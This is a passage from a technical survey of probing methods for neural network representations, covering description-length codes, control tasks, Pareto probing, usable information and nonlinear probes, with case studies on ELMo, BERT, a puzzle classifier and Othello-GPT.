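| Next 200 | 0.30 | 60 | 1.00 | 200 |
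| Last 600 | 0.15 | 90 | 0.97 | 582 |
| All 1,000 | | 310 | | 984 |

The uniform code is 1,000 bits long. The probe's code is 690 bits shorter on the real task and 16 bits shorter on the control. In the second block, the control probe uses slightly more than 1 bit per label because it makes some confident wrong guesses after seeing 100 arbitrary labels. By the last block, a few common words have recurred often enough to improve its predictions.

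Voita and Titov also split the online codelength into a data part, which is the cross-entropy of a probe trained on all the labels, and a model part, which is the remainder. If the final probe in the example had a cross-entropy of 0.1 bits per label, the data part would be 100 bits and the model part 210. Treating the remainder as a description of the probe was at first only an intuition. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the remainder is an upper bound on a description length for the weights, measured relative to the distribution of weights that the learning algorithm tends to produce.

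### Results for ELMo

Voita and Titov used Hewitt and Liang's MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units and no dropout. They report accuracy on test data, while Hewitt and Liang used development data, so the accuracies differ slightly from the earlier ones. Each cell gives the real task first and the control task second. A kbit is about a thousand bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kbits) | Online code (kbits) |
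|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones. A word has the same vector in every sentence at that layer, so the probe cannot distinguish "run" the noun from "run" the verb, whereas the random tag for "run" is always the same. The real tags still have a shorter codelength, because words with similar vectors tend to share real tags, while the probe has to learn each word's random tag from occurrences of that word.

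The control codes are still very short compared with the uniform code, which needs about 5,100 kbits for the 950,028 training tags. At layer 0 the probe compressed the random tags by a factor of 17, although ELMo cannot contain them. An auditor who reports only that a property compresses well relative to the uniform code may be reporting only that the probe memorized a tag for each word.

The variational code also shows how much of each probe remained after training. The probes started with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units each.

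| ELMo layer | Real tags: inputs, first hidden layer, second hidden layer | Random tags: inputs, first hidden layer, second hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 406, 33, 49 | 427, 214, 137 |
| 1 | 664, 55, 35 | 824, 272, 260 |
| 2 | 750, 75, 41 | 815, 308, 481 |

Each hidden layer retained 33 to 75 units for real tags and 137 to 481 for random tags. Hewitt and Liang had reached a similar conclusion by manually trying small probes.

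To test whether codelength depends on the probe, Voita and Titov repeated the experiment in ten settings, with one or two hidden layers of 50, 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the control in all but the two settings with 50 units per hidden layer. They count those eight results as wrong. The online code was longer for the control in all ten settings.

Across probes, the online codelength at layer 0 ranged from 163 to 173 kbits for the real task and from 275 to 438 kbits for the control, so the gap between the two varied from 109 to 274 kbits. Voita and Titov's conclusion that MDL needs no search for the right probe holds for the ranking and the real task, but not for the control. An auditor who reports the gap still has to say which probe produced it.

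Codelength also separates ELMo's two LSTM layers more consistently than accuracy does. Layer 1 was more accurate than layer 2 with one random seed (97.48% against 97.31%) and less accurate with another (97.38% against 97.48%). The online code for real tags was 96 kbits at layer 1 and 115 at layer 2, and the layers stayed well apart across five seeds. But random tags also had a shorter code at layer 1, and the gap between the control and real tasks was larger at layer 2 (602 kbits against 419), as selectivity was. The codelength results are therefore still consistent with Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that layer 1 owes its lead to word identity.

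### Comparison with an untrained ELMo

Voita and Titov next replaced all the weights above ELMo's word vectors with random ones and compared seven tasks. Besides tags, the probes had to identify phrase types, grammatical relations, named entities, semantic roles (such as who performed an action), whether two expressions refer to the same thing, and how two nouns are related. The codelengths are for the online code.

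| Task | Word vectors (kbits) | Untrained layer 1 (kbits) | Trained layer 1 (kbits) | Accuracy, untrained / trained layer 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tags | 462 | 294 | 192 | 95.7 / 97.8 |
| Phrase types | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 | 77.6 / 86.4 |
| Grammatical relations | 175 | 106 | 74 | 90.3 / 94.0 |
| Named entities | 40 | 35 | 27 | 93.5 / 95.0 |
| Semantic roles | 381 | 365 | 212 | 84.4 / 91.9 |
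| Coreference | 60 | 65 | 51 | 90.7 / 92.9 |
| Relations between nouns | 15.9 | 11.8 | 8.8 | 69.1 / 75.2 |

Training shortened the code on every task, but by very different amounts. For tags, the trained layer saved 270 kbits over the word vectors, and the untrained layer saved 168. Most of the saving therefore came from random weights that mix in information from neighbouring words, with no learning above the word vectors. For phrase types, the trained layer saved 579 kbits and the untrained layer only 68, so the evidence that ELMo learned something is much stronger.

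Coreference is an exception to the paper's general account. The online code was longer on the untrained layer than on the word vectors alone. With the variational code, layer 2 of the trained model needed 56.8 kbits and the same layer of the untrained model needed 54.3, although the trained layer gave higher accuracy (92.2% against 90.4%). An auditor who relied on the variational codelength here would have ranked the untrained network first.

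### Pricing linear and nonlinear probes in the same unit

The best fit to the training labels automatically favours a wider probe family, but codelength does not, because a wider family may need more examples to learn. An auditor can therefore use codelength to compare families.

Suppose the 310 bits in the worked example came from an MLP, and a linear probe uses 100, 58, 110 and 270 bits on the same four blocks, or 538 in total. A codelength of L bits means that the procedure gave the observed labels a combined probability of 2^(−L), so the MLP procedure gave them a probability 2²²⁸ times higher than the linear one did. This is strong evidence that the labels depend on the activations in a way that a linear probe fits poorly. After 200 labels, however, the linear probe had used 158 bits and the MLP 160, so an auditor who stopped there would have found no sign of nonlinear structure.

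The sender can also switch between families. In the scheme that *Rissanen Data Analysis* (2021) describes, the sender trains M kinds of model, uses the best one for each block and sends log₂ M bits per block to tell the receiver which it used. With two families and three blocks after the first, this adds 3 bits. The sender would use the linear probe for the second block and the MLP afterwards, for a total of 311 bits. A few more families would add only a few more bits.

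Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, made this kind of comparison on 28 language tasks. They used the Bayesian evidence, the probability that a probe family and its prior assign to the labels, averaged over all possible weights. Its negative logarithm is a codelength. For each task and representation, they chose among linear probes and MLPs with one or two hidden layers of 100 units, with varying weight decay.

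On the tasks about words and pairs of words, the method usually selected a nonlinear probe, but it did not simply pick the largest one. When Immer and colleagues replaced the activations with random vectors drawn separately for each token, the method always selected a linear probe that predicted the most common label. It also always selected a linear probe on two sentence tasks, BoolQ and RTE, but they suspect that the probes there mostly ignored the activations.

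An MLP probe can have a shorter code than a linear probe even if the model did not compute the property, because the nonlinear relation between activations and labels may already exist in the input. For example, Kim and Kim's MLP probe had to compute the variance itself on PatchTST's embedding, and its code there would almost certainly have been shorter than the linear probe's. An auditor can check for this by measuring both codes again on an earlier layer or an untrained network.

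### What the codelength depends on

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, object that the results depend on the choice of prior, which a researcher can always "hack" to favour certain probes. In the formula for a single weight, a weight with mean 3 takes 6.5 bits to describe under a prior centred on 0 and none under an equally wide prior centred on 3. An auditor could centre the prior on an MLP that already computes variance, and then use that MLP while adding almost nothing to the description length. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) notes more generally that a model with a short description under one code can have a very long one under another.

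The objection is most serious when the auditor compares families, because each family has its own prior. It matters less when the auditor uses the same probe and prior to compare two layers, or a real task and its control. Fixing the prior before looking at any labels prevents deliberate tuning but doesn't make the prior correct.

The online code has no explicit prior, but *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that it depends on the learning algorithm instead. The starting weights, learning rate and regularisation determine which rules a probe learns quickly, and so which properties get short codes. An auditor who tries a fixed list of 100 settings and reports the shortest code should add log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, to tell the receiver which setting to use. This accounts for choosing among the settings, but not for the possibility that all 100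 suit one kind of property better than another.

Either code gives only an upper bound on the shortest possible description, so a long code can reflect a poor method. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Blier and Ollivier needed 22.2 kbits with a variational code and 4.1 with the online code. On CIFAR-10 they needed 89.0 and 45.3. Voita and Titov found that the two codes agreed much more closely on ELMo, and suggest that the earlier variational method may explain the larger gaps. An auditor who used only an inefficient code could miss information that a model encodes.

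The total also depends on the block schedule. In the worked example, suppose the sender skips the retraining after 200 labels. The sender must then use the probe trained on 100 labels to encode the next 300, at 0.6 bits each if its performance holds. Those labels take 180 bits instead of 120, so the total rises from 310 to 370 even though the model and the data haven't changed. Voita and Titov's schedule also works badly on small datasets. With 1,000 examples, its first block of 0.1% is a single example, and the first probe would train on that alone.

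### Small datasets

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) repeated the ELMo tagging experiment in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* and found that more data can change which layer has the shortest code. They measured codelength in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits).

| Examples | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| 474,838 | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |

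The word vectors had the shortest code with 461 examples but by far the longest with 474,838. Audit datasets are often closer in size to the smaller sample. Codelength also depends on the order of the examples, especially in small datasets, and Whitney and colleagues average over resampled datasets to reduce this dependence.

They also give a theoretical example that is directly relevant to nonlinear encodings. Each input is a string of d random bits, and its label records whether the number of ones in certain fixed positions is odd. One representation contains a noisy copy of the label, and the other is the raw string, with no precomputed label.

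With d = 100 and a copy that is wrong 10% of the time, the noisy copy takes 0.469 bits per example, however many examples there are. For the raw string, a learner that solves linear equations over bits uses 1 bit for each example that is independent of the earlier ones and none for the others. Since there can be only 100 independent examples, its code never exceeds 100 bits. The noisy copy has the shorter code up to 213 examples, after which the raw string does.

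Learning a rule adds bits to the codelength only once, while a noisy label adds bits on every example. With enough data, the codelength is therefore shorter for activations that keep a complete record of the input than for those that hold a partly computed answer, provided the probe can learn the rule. High accuracy has the same problem when activations preserve the input. Counting the bits needed to describe the probe means that the problem appears only in larger datasets.

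### Deciding how short is short enough

Codelength gives a clear test against pure chance. If a fair coin decides each of n yes-or-no labels independently, a code chosen in advance has a probability of at most 2^(−k) of saving k bits or more. If the code assigns probability q(y) to a sequence of labels y, it saves log₂(q(y)/2^(−n)) bits on that sequence. The ratio inside the logarithm averages 1 over all 2ⁿ equally likely sequences, because the q(y) sum to 1. A ratio that is never negative and averages 1 can be 2ᵏ or more at most a fraction 2^(−k) of the time.

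The probability of saving 20 bits by luck is therefore below one in a million. But a saving of that size is far too small to support a finding about the model, since the probe on ELMo's word vectors saved about 4,800 kbits on random tags. The uniform code is also the wrong baseline for unbalanced labels. If 90% of 1,000 labels are "no", a code that uses only this proportion, and not the activations, needs 469 bits.

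No particular codelength marks the point at which a model represents a property. Whitney and colleagues criticise MDL for having no predefined notion of success and propose surplus description length, which counts only the loss above a tolerance ε that the researcher sets:

surplus description length = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε)

Here L(i) is the expected loss of a probe trained on i examples. With ε at 0.1 nats and the large ELMo dataset, the surplus was 2,765 nats for layer 1 and 7,070 for layer 2. No probe on layer 0 reached that tolerance, so its surplus is known only to exceed 40,882 nats. With 461 examples, all three results were lower bounds of this kind. An auditor with such results would need to collect more data before ranking the layers, and would still have to justify the choice of ε.

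### Recent use and the missing controls

Recent studies report codelengths in incompatible ways. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) divides the uniform codelength by the online codelength, so a higher score is better. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) divides the online codelength by the uniform one and also calls the result compression. The worked example would score 3.2 on the first scale and 0.31 on the second.

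The subphoneme study chose MDL because accuracy can be high even with random labels or untrained networks. That is a good reason to prefer codelength to accuracy, but a compression score still needs a matched control, because even ELMo's random tags compressed 17-fold.

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, apply the online code to explanations instead of activations. They compare four methods that score how much each input token contributed to a model's answer. A probe takes the highest scores as input and predicts whether the model answered from the supplied text or from memory. They report the average number of bits per answer, a measure they added because their estimate of mutual information was prone to overfitting.

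Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, pair codelengths with a control. They studied a small version of Chronos-Bolt, Amazon's model for forecasting time series, and used linear probes to sort pure sine waves into higher and lower frequency bands. They scored each probe by the share of the uniform codelength it saved. The score was close to 1 in all four decoder blocks and lower at the output layer, where average accuracy was 95.7%. With uniformly sampled random labels, the probes saved nothing and sometimes needed a longer code than the uniform one, which Pagani and colleagues take as confirmation that the probes are selective.

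If they drew a separate label for each example, as their description suggests, this control has the same weakness as shuffled labels, because no probe could be expected to beat the uniform code. Giving each frequency one fixed random label would have been more informative, since the same frequency occurs at many phases in their data and a probe could have reused a memorised label.

They also tested whether the model uses the information. They erased the linear distinction between low and high frequencies from the model's layers and had it continue the waves. Its typical frequency error was 137.7 Hz before the erasure and at most 140.8 Hz after. The model was already poor at continuing all but the lowest frequencies, so it had little performance to lose. Still, the near-perfect compression did not indicate how small the effect would be.

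## Syntax in BERT: accuracy against probe complexity

Selectivity and codelength both penalise a probe for memorising. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue instead that a researcher should always use the most accurate probe available, however complex. They illustrate this with part-of-speech tags and BERT, a 2018 Google language model that reads a whole sentence at once and produces a vector for each word that depends on its context. Their argument also leads them to doubt that probing can reveal anything about a model.

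### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel and colleagues propose that probing should estimate mutual information, the number of bits by which the activations R reduce uncertainty about the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the entropy of the labels, which is the average number of bits needed to send one label to someone who knows only how common each label is. H(T | R) is the average number still needed when that person has the activations and uses them perfectly. Nobody knows the perfect predictions, but every probe q has an average loss on new data, in bits, of

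loss of q = H(T | R) + KL(p ‖ q)

Here p is the true distribution of labels given the activations. The KL divergence is never negative, so

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − loss of q

Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. English tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the best probe on BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits, so BERT's activations carry at least 3.38 bits about the tag. A simpler probe with a loss of 0.6 bits would give a correct but looser bound of 3.01 bits. On this view, it doesn't matter whether a probe reads the tag or learns the task, because either way the information must be in the activations.

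They also object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. Speakers have to learn words one at a time.

### Why a perfect probe measures only the sentence

Processing a sentence S cannot add information about its labels, so I(T; BERT(S)) is at most I(T; S). If no two sentences produce the same activations, it is possible in principle to recover the sentence from them. Recovering it is also a form of processing, so I(T; S) is at most I(T; BERT(S)). The two quantities must be equal:

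I(T; BERT(S)) = I(T; S)

The right-hand side does not depend on BERT. The mutual information between representation and label is the same for every network that preserves its input, and this generally includes untrained transformers, by the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues. Better probes bring the estimates for all these networks closer to this shared value, which shrinks the differences an auditor is looking for.

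Pimentel and colleagues also draw this conclusion. They then consider how much more information BERT's activations carry than a version without context. With perfect probes, this gain equals the information that the rest of the sentence adds to the word, so it is again a fact about language.

They nevertheless estimated the gain for multilingual BERT in 11 languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLPs of different sizes and kept the best. Their main baseline was fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context.

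| Language | Entropy of tags (bits) | Loss with BERT | Loss with fastText | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Finnish | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |

The estimated gain from BERT over fastText was negative in six of the 11 languages. The true gain cannot be negative, because BERT's activations determine the word and the word determines its fastText vector. With limited training data, the probes failed to extract from BERT what they could easily extract from fastText. The experiment therefore measured how easy the tags were to extract, which mutual information does not reflect. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should work on defining ease of extraction.

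### Measuring a probe's complexity

*Pareto Probing*, which Pimentel wrote with Saphra and others later in 2020, treats accuracy and simplicity as separate goals and compares representations by the accuracy probes reach at each level of complexity.

For linear probes, the paper uses two measures of the weight matrix W, which has one row of weights per label. Any matrix can be broken down into independent directions, each with a singular value that describes how strongly the matrix stretches its input in that direction. The rank is the number of singular values above zero, and the nuclear norm is their sum. A matrix with singular values 3 and 0.01 has rank 2 and nuclear norm 3.01, so the nuclear norm almost ignores a direction that the rank counts in full. To obtain probes of different complexity, the researchers minimised

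loss + λ × nuclear norm of W

for many values of λ. They trained other probes with a fixed limit on the rank.

These measures do not apply to MLPs, so the researchers measured memorisation instead. They shuffled the labels among individual words, trained the MLP on the result and recorded its accuracy on the same data. Unlike held-out accuracy, this training accuracy shows how many arbitrary labels a probe can store. In a second version, they also shuffled the words so that the MLP could not use the structure of real sentences to help it memorise.

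How much a probe can memorise also depends on the representation, as Li and colleagues found for control tasks. Since fastText gives every occurrence of a word the same vector, no probe can memorise two different tags for that word. The same MLP may therefore count as simpler on fastText than on BERT.

### The frontier and its hypervolume

A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. Together, these probes form the Pareto frontier. Suppose four probes on one representation have these invented results, with complexity given as a share of the maximum allowed:

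| Probe | Complexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.90 |

Probe C is not on the frontier, because B is simpler and more accurate. The hypervolume is the area under the frontier:

0.2 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.725

A representation on which every probe scored 72.5%, even at zero complexity, would have the same hypervolume. The paper therefore advises showing the curves along with the areas. The area also depends on the maximum complexity, which was 400 for the nuclear norm on the tagging task.

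### Where one-hot codes beat BERT

One of the baselines was a one-hot code, which encodes only the word's identity. When complexity was measured by the nuclear norm, the simplest probes tagged more accurately from one-hot codes than from BERT in all five languages tested. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, at least one of fastText and one-hot codes beat BERT at every level of complexity. A researcher who trusted only very simple probes would have to conclude that one-hot codes contain more syntax than BERT does.

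*Pareto Probing* explains this by arguing that word identity is the best single clue to a tag and that a one-hot code makes it as easy to read as possible. In English, guessing each word's most common tag from the training data was already 86% accurate.

The comparison was uneven, however. The vectors for the one-hot codes were trained along with the probe, while the other representations stayed fixed. The nuclear norm counts only the weights in W, so doubling every vector and halving W halves the norm without changing the predictions. Some of the apparent simplicity of the one-hot probes may therefore come from weights that the norm leaves out. An auditor who uses the nuclear norm should at least put all representations on the same scale.

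### Full parsing separates the representations

The researchers suspected that tagging was too easy to show what BERT adds. They therefore also trained probes to find every word's grammatical parent in a sentence, a task called dependency parsing. Their probe passed each word's vector through MLPs and scored every possible pair of words, without any layers of its own for reading context. These are the hypervolumes with memorisation as the measure of complexity:

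| Language | Tags: BERT | Tags: fastText | Tags: one-hot | Parsing: BERT | Parsing: fastText | Parsing: one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| English | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Finnish | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Marathi | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Turkish | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

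In English, BERT's lead over fastText was 0.04 on tagging and 0.17 on parsing. MLPs that could memorise little were about as accurate on tagging as those that could memorise a lot, while parsing accuracy rose with probe complexity. In Marathi, fastText stayed slightly ahead of BERT, an exception the paper doesn't discuss. The Marathi data contained only about 3,000 training words, which may have been too few for a probe to learn to parse from BERT.

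Even in parsing, one-hot codes again gave the best results when probe complexity, measured by the nuclear norm, was strictly limited. An auditor who wants to know what a model adds to its input therefore needs a property that is not easy to predict from the input alone, and probes expressive enough to extract it.

### Splitting the probe's loss

Pimentel and colleagues had called the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it" a false dichotomy. Zhu and Rudzicz defend the distinction in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* by rearranging the formula for the loss:

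loss of q = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(T) depends only on the data, so a low loss can come from high mutual information or from a small KL term. Zhu and Rudzicz take the first to mean that the representation is rich in knowledge, and the second to mean that the probe has learned the task.

The formula is correct, but it does not separate the model's contribution from the probe's. If two networks preserve their input, their activations have the same mutual information with the label, so any difference in loss comes from the KL term. That term depends on the activations as well as the probe, because a probe can get closer to p when the network has already done part of the computation needed to predict the label.

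Their analysis of control tasks has a related problem. It treats the random labels as independent of the activations and concludes that the control loss minus the real loss approximates I(T; R). But in Hewitt and Liang's control, a word always has the same random label, so activations that identify the word also determine the label. The control loss is then just its own KL term, and

control loss − real loss = KL(control) − KL(real) − H(T | R)

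For tags, the last term is close to zero because the sentence nearly always determines the tag. The remainder reflects how much harder the random task is for the probe. This is useful to an auditor, but it is not an estimate of mutual information.

### Information that a probe family can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, change the definition of information. An encrypted message contains everything that the plain text does, but a reader without the key cannot use it. They therefore define information relative to a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes:

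H_V(Y | X) = the lowest expected loss that any predictor in V can reach when given X

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

The result is called V-information or usable information. The family V must include predictors that ignore X, so the information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information.

Suppose two activations are each +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and the label records whether their signs match. The best linear probe gives each label a probability of one half, so the linear V-information is 0 bits. A quadratic probe can use the product of the activations, so the quadratic V-information is 1 bit. If the network's next layer outputs that product as an activation, the linear V-information rises from 0 to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit. V-information can therefore reflect the computation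 a layer has done.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to reasoning models. A maths question with a unique answer already determines that answer, so further training cannot add mutual information between the two, but it can make more of that information usable.

V-information leaves the choice of probe family to the auditor. If the family is wide enough, all input-preserving networks look the same again. Hewitt and colleagues treat the family as a hypothesis about how the model encodes a property, to be chosen for reasons outside the theory. That hypothesis can be nonlinear. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. The probe used a radial basis function kernel, which compares activations by their distance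 from one another.

Unlike codelength, V-information does not count the cost of learning the probe. It is defined by the best predictor in the family, which an auditor can only approximate from data. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the estimate from N examples is wrong by at most

4 × (Rademacher complexity of V) + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

Rademacher complexity measures how well the family's log-probabilities can fit random noise on N examples, and B is a limit on the size of those log-probabilities. With 10,000 examples, B = 5 and 95% confidence, the second term alone is 0.27 nats, or 0.39 bits, which is more than twice the gap between BERT and fastText on English tags. Worst-case guarantees like this are usually loose, but the first term shows that wider families need more data.

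The estimate also applies only to data like the probe's training data. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that averaging the scores over a subgroup of examples does not strictly give the V-information for that subgroup, because the probe was trained on a different distribution.

### Subtracting what a baseline already provides

A common way to credit a layer only with what it adds is to probe a baseline, such as the word vectors B, and subtract its score from the score for the layer's activations H:

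I_V(H → Y) − I_V(B → Y)

This penalises a layer for discarding what the word vectors contain. Hewitt and colleagues introduced conditional probing, which avoids the penalty by giving both probes the word vectors. The difference between the probes' losses estimates the conditional V-information, I_V(H → Y | B).

With mutual information, subtracting the baseline and conditioning on it give the same result whenever the activations determine the baseline. The two measures can differ for a restricted family of probes, because a linear probe may be unable to reconstruct the word vectors from a later layer. On ELMo, subtraction gave linear V-information about tags of 0.20 bits for layer 1 and 0.16 for layer 2. Conditioning gave 0.22 and 0.20, halving the gap between the layers. In RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, the pattern across layers depended on the measure for tags, but not for named entities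 or sentiment.

Conditional information can still miss a property. For example, if a label depends on whether a sign in B matches a sign in H, a linear probe on both finds nothing. Positive conditional information also does not prove that the layer learned anything in training, as the untrained ELMo showed.

The baseline needs the same probe family as the probe on the layer. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* tested for spatial relations in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. At layer 2, the MLP probe scored 0.214 on the study's own scale, higher than the linear probe. The same MLP scored 0.218 on plain word counts. Without this baseline, an auditor could have taken the MLP's advantage over the linear probe as evidence of a nonlinear encoding.

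### A limit on what a probe can memorise

A direct way to rule out memorisation would be to show that a probe is too small to store the labels. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, derive such a limit for yes-or-no labels. They assume that each of N labels is an independent coin toss and that the probe's trained parameters can hold at most P bits. The probe's expected accuracy on its training data is then at most

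1/2 + √((ln 2 / 2) × P / N)

The proof starts from the fact that the predictions can carry at most P bits about the labels. At least N − P bits of uncertainty therefore remain, which sets a minimum error rate.

With 20,000 examples and a probe that can hold 1,000 bits, the limit is 0.5 + √(0.3466 × 0.05), or about 63%. Once P exceeds about 0.72N, here roughly 14,400 bits, the limit is 100% and rules nothing out. A linear probe on 4,096 activations has 4,097 parameters, or 65,552 bits at 16 bits each. To get a useful limit, an auditor would have to show that the probe's effective capacity is far smaller. Zhang and colleagues assume a value for P without measuring it.

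The limit applies to training accuracy, not held-out accuracy. When labels follow a rule, high training accuracy does not imply that the model already contains information about them, although Zhang and colleagues infer that it does. For example, a probe needs very few bits to check whether two activations have the same sign, and if that check determined the labels, the probe could label 20,000 examples perfectly. The answers to the logic puzzles in their study also follow from rules. Exceeding the limit shows that the labels were not random, which the auditor usually already knew.

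Their comparison with a randomly initialised model is better evidence. On one set of true-or-false logic puzzles, test accuracy was 80.65% with the trained model and 51.20% with the random one. The random model's results were not close to majority guessing on every task, although they describe them that way. On a four-way task about chains of syllogisms, probes on the random model reached 55.00%, compared with 25% for guessing and 100% for the trained model.

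### Widening a probe on a robot model

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, varied the capacity of probes on π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. They trained MLPs of increasing width at the first layer of its language model to predict what fraction of a task remained, using either real or shuffled labels. The performance gap between the real and shuffled labels stayed large even for wide probes, and they conclude that the readable progress signal is a meaningful property of the layer.

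That conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports. They hold out whole episodes for testing, so a gap would appear at any width where the probe learns the real task, which is the usual weakness of shuffled labels as a control. Training accuracy on the shuffled labels, as in *Pareto Probing*, would have shown how much each MLP could memorise.

A linear probe at the same layer explained 95% of the variation in progress (R² = 0.95). In a more informative test, the researchers changed the object named in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, while leaving the images unchanged. The probe's output barely changed, so it was probably estimating progress from the images alone. In a separate test with fruit, however, the robot also reached for the original target in all ten episodes, despite the changed word. The probe's output may therefore have matched what the robot was doing,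 even though it was wrong about progress on the instructed task.

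## Features a linear probe misses: widening the probe in steps

When a linear probe finds nothing, an auditor has to decide how much to widen it. The right amount depends on how the network stores the property. Adding one squared term is sometimes enough, but in other cases even an MLP fails.

### Two properties on one axis

A small text classifier, published as a puzzle for people learning AI safety, stores one property in a form that linear probes miss completely. An encoder turns a short text into 384 numbers. A five-layer network uses these numbers to predict eight yes-or-no properties, such as whether the text mentions a food, a country or a person, each with about 95% accuracy or better.

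In July 2026, someone who solved the puzzle trained linear and MLP probes on the 64 activations of the network's second layer. Both probes had an AUROC of at least 0.995 for seven of the properties. For "country", the MLP probe had an AUROC of 0.987, but the linear probe's was 0.487, which is about chance.

The solver first checked whether "country" was just a logical combination of two other properties, and found that no such combination matched more than 51.2% of the labels. A quadratic probe on the eight directions along which the activations varied most then reached 0.973. The product terms of a quadratic probe always equal a weighted sum of squares:

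Σ λₖ(vₖ·h)²

Here the vₖ are perpendicular directions, and vₖ·h is the projection of the activations on one of them. In the country probe, one weight (−8.47) was more than three times as large in magnitude as any other. The probe therefore mostly measured how far the activations lay from zero along a single direction, with a short distance meaning "country". That direction was close to the one the linear probe used for "food" (cosine similarity 0.87). The squared projection on the food direction alone predicted "country" with an AUROC of 0.976.

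A simplified version with invented numbers shows why squaring works. Let f be +1 if a text mentions food and −1 if it does not. Suppose its projection on the food axis is

u = f × r

where r is 1 for texts that mention a country and 3 for texts that do not. The four kinds of text then lie at −3, −1, 1 and 3. The sign of u gives "food", so a linear probe reads that property easily. For "country", the labels along the axis run no, yes, yes, no.

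Food and country were almost independent in the puzzle's data, so the four positions are about equally common. A random text with a country (at −1 or 1) has a higher projection than a random text without one (at −3 or 3) only when the second text is at −3, which happens half the time. The AUROC is therefore 0.5. Squaring removes the sign, because f² is always 1:

u² = f²r² = r²

The square (w·h)² is 1 for every text that mentions a country and 9 for every other text. A quadratic probe can compute it because it is a weighted sum of products of activations.

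The solver did not run a control task, compare this layer with an earlier one or an untrained copy, or intervene on the activations. The missing control task matters least because the food axis came from food labels, so the squared projection has no weights fitted to the country labels and cannot have memorised which words are countries. The later layers also receive all their information through this layer, so the network must get its answer about countries from these activations.

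It is still unclear whether the network reads that answer from the food axis. In the simplified version, an auditor could test this by moving a text's projection from 3 to 1 and keeping everything else fixed. The network should then output a country, and its answer about food should stay the same.

### Othello and the choice of labels

A property can also look nonlinear because the auditor's labels differ from the ones the network uses. In the simplified classifier, a linear probe cannot read "mentions a country" but can read "mentions food and no country", because only texts with the second property lie at 3.

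The best-known case involves Othello, a board game played with black and white discs. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a GPT-style model on lists of moves, without showing it the board. They then trained probes to predict from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was empty, black or white. MLP probes predicted the squares' states accurately but linear probes did not, which suggested that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

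Later that year, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg relabelled the squares as empty, "mine" or "theirs", relative to the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes read the board accurately. Both groups also edited the activations, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) list the original result among the challenges to linearity, but refer readers to the later one.

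For an occupied square, let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The disc belongs to the player about to move when

m = c × t

is +1. Since t² = 1, it follows that c = m × t. If the activations hold m and t along separate directions, reading the colour means multiplying them, which a linear probe cannot do. An MLP can learn the multiplication. The model did track the board, but the probe converted "mine" and "theirs" into black and white.

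An auditor who suspects this can split the examples by a simple variable, such as whose turn it is, and train a linear probe on each group. Because t is constant within each group, c equals m in one group and −m in the other, and a linear probe can read it in both. When an MLP outperforms a linear probe, it is worth trying other labels before concluding that the model uses a nonlinear code.

### Adding polynomial terms one at a time

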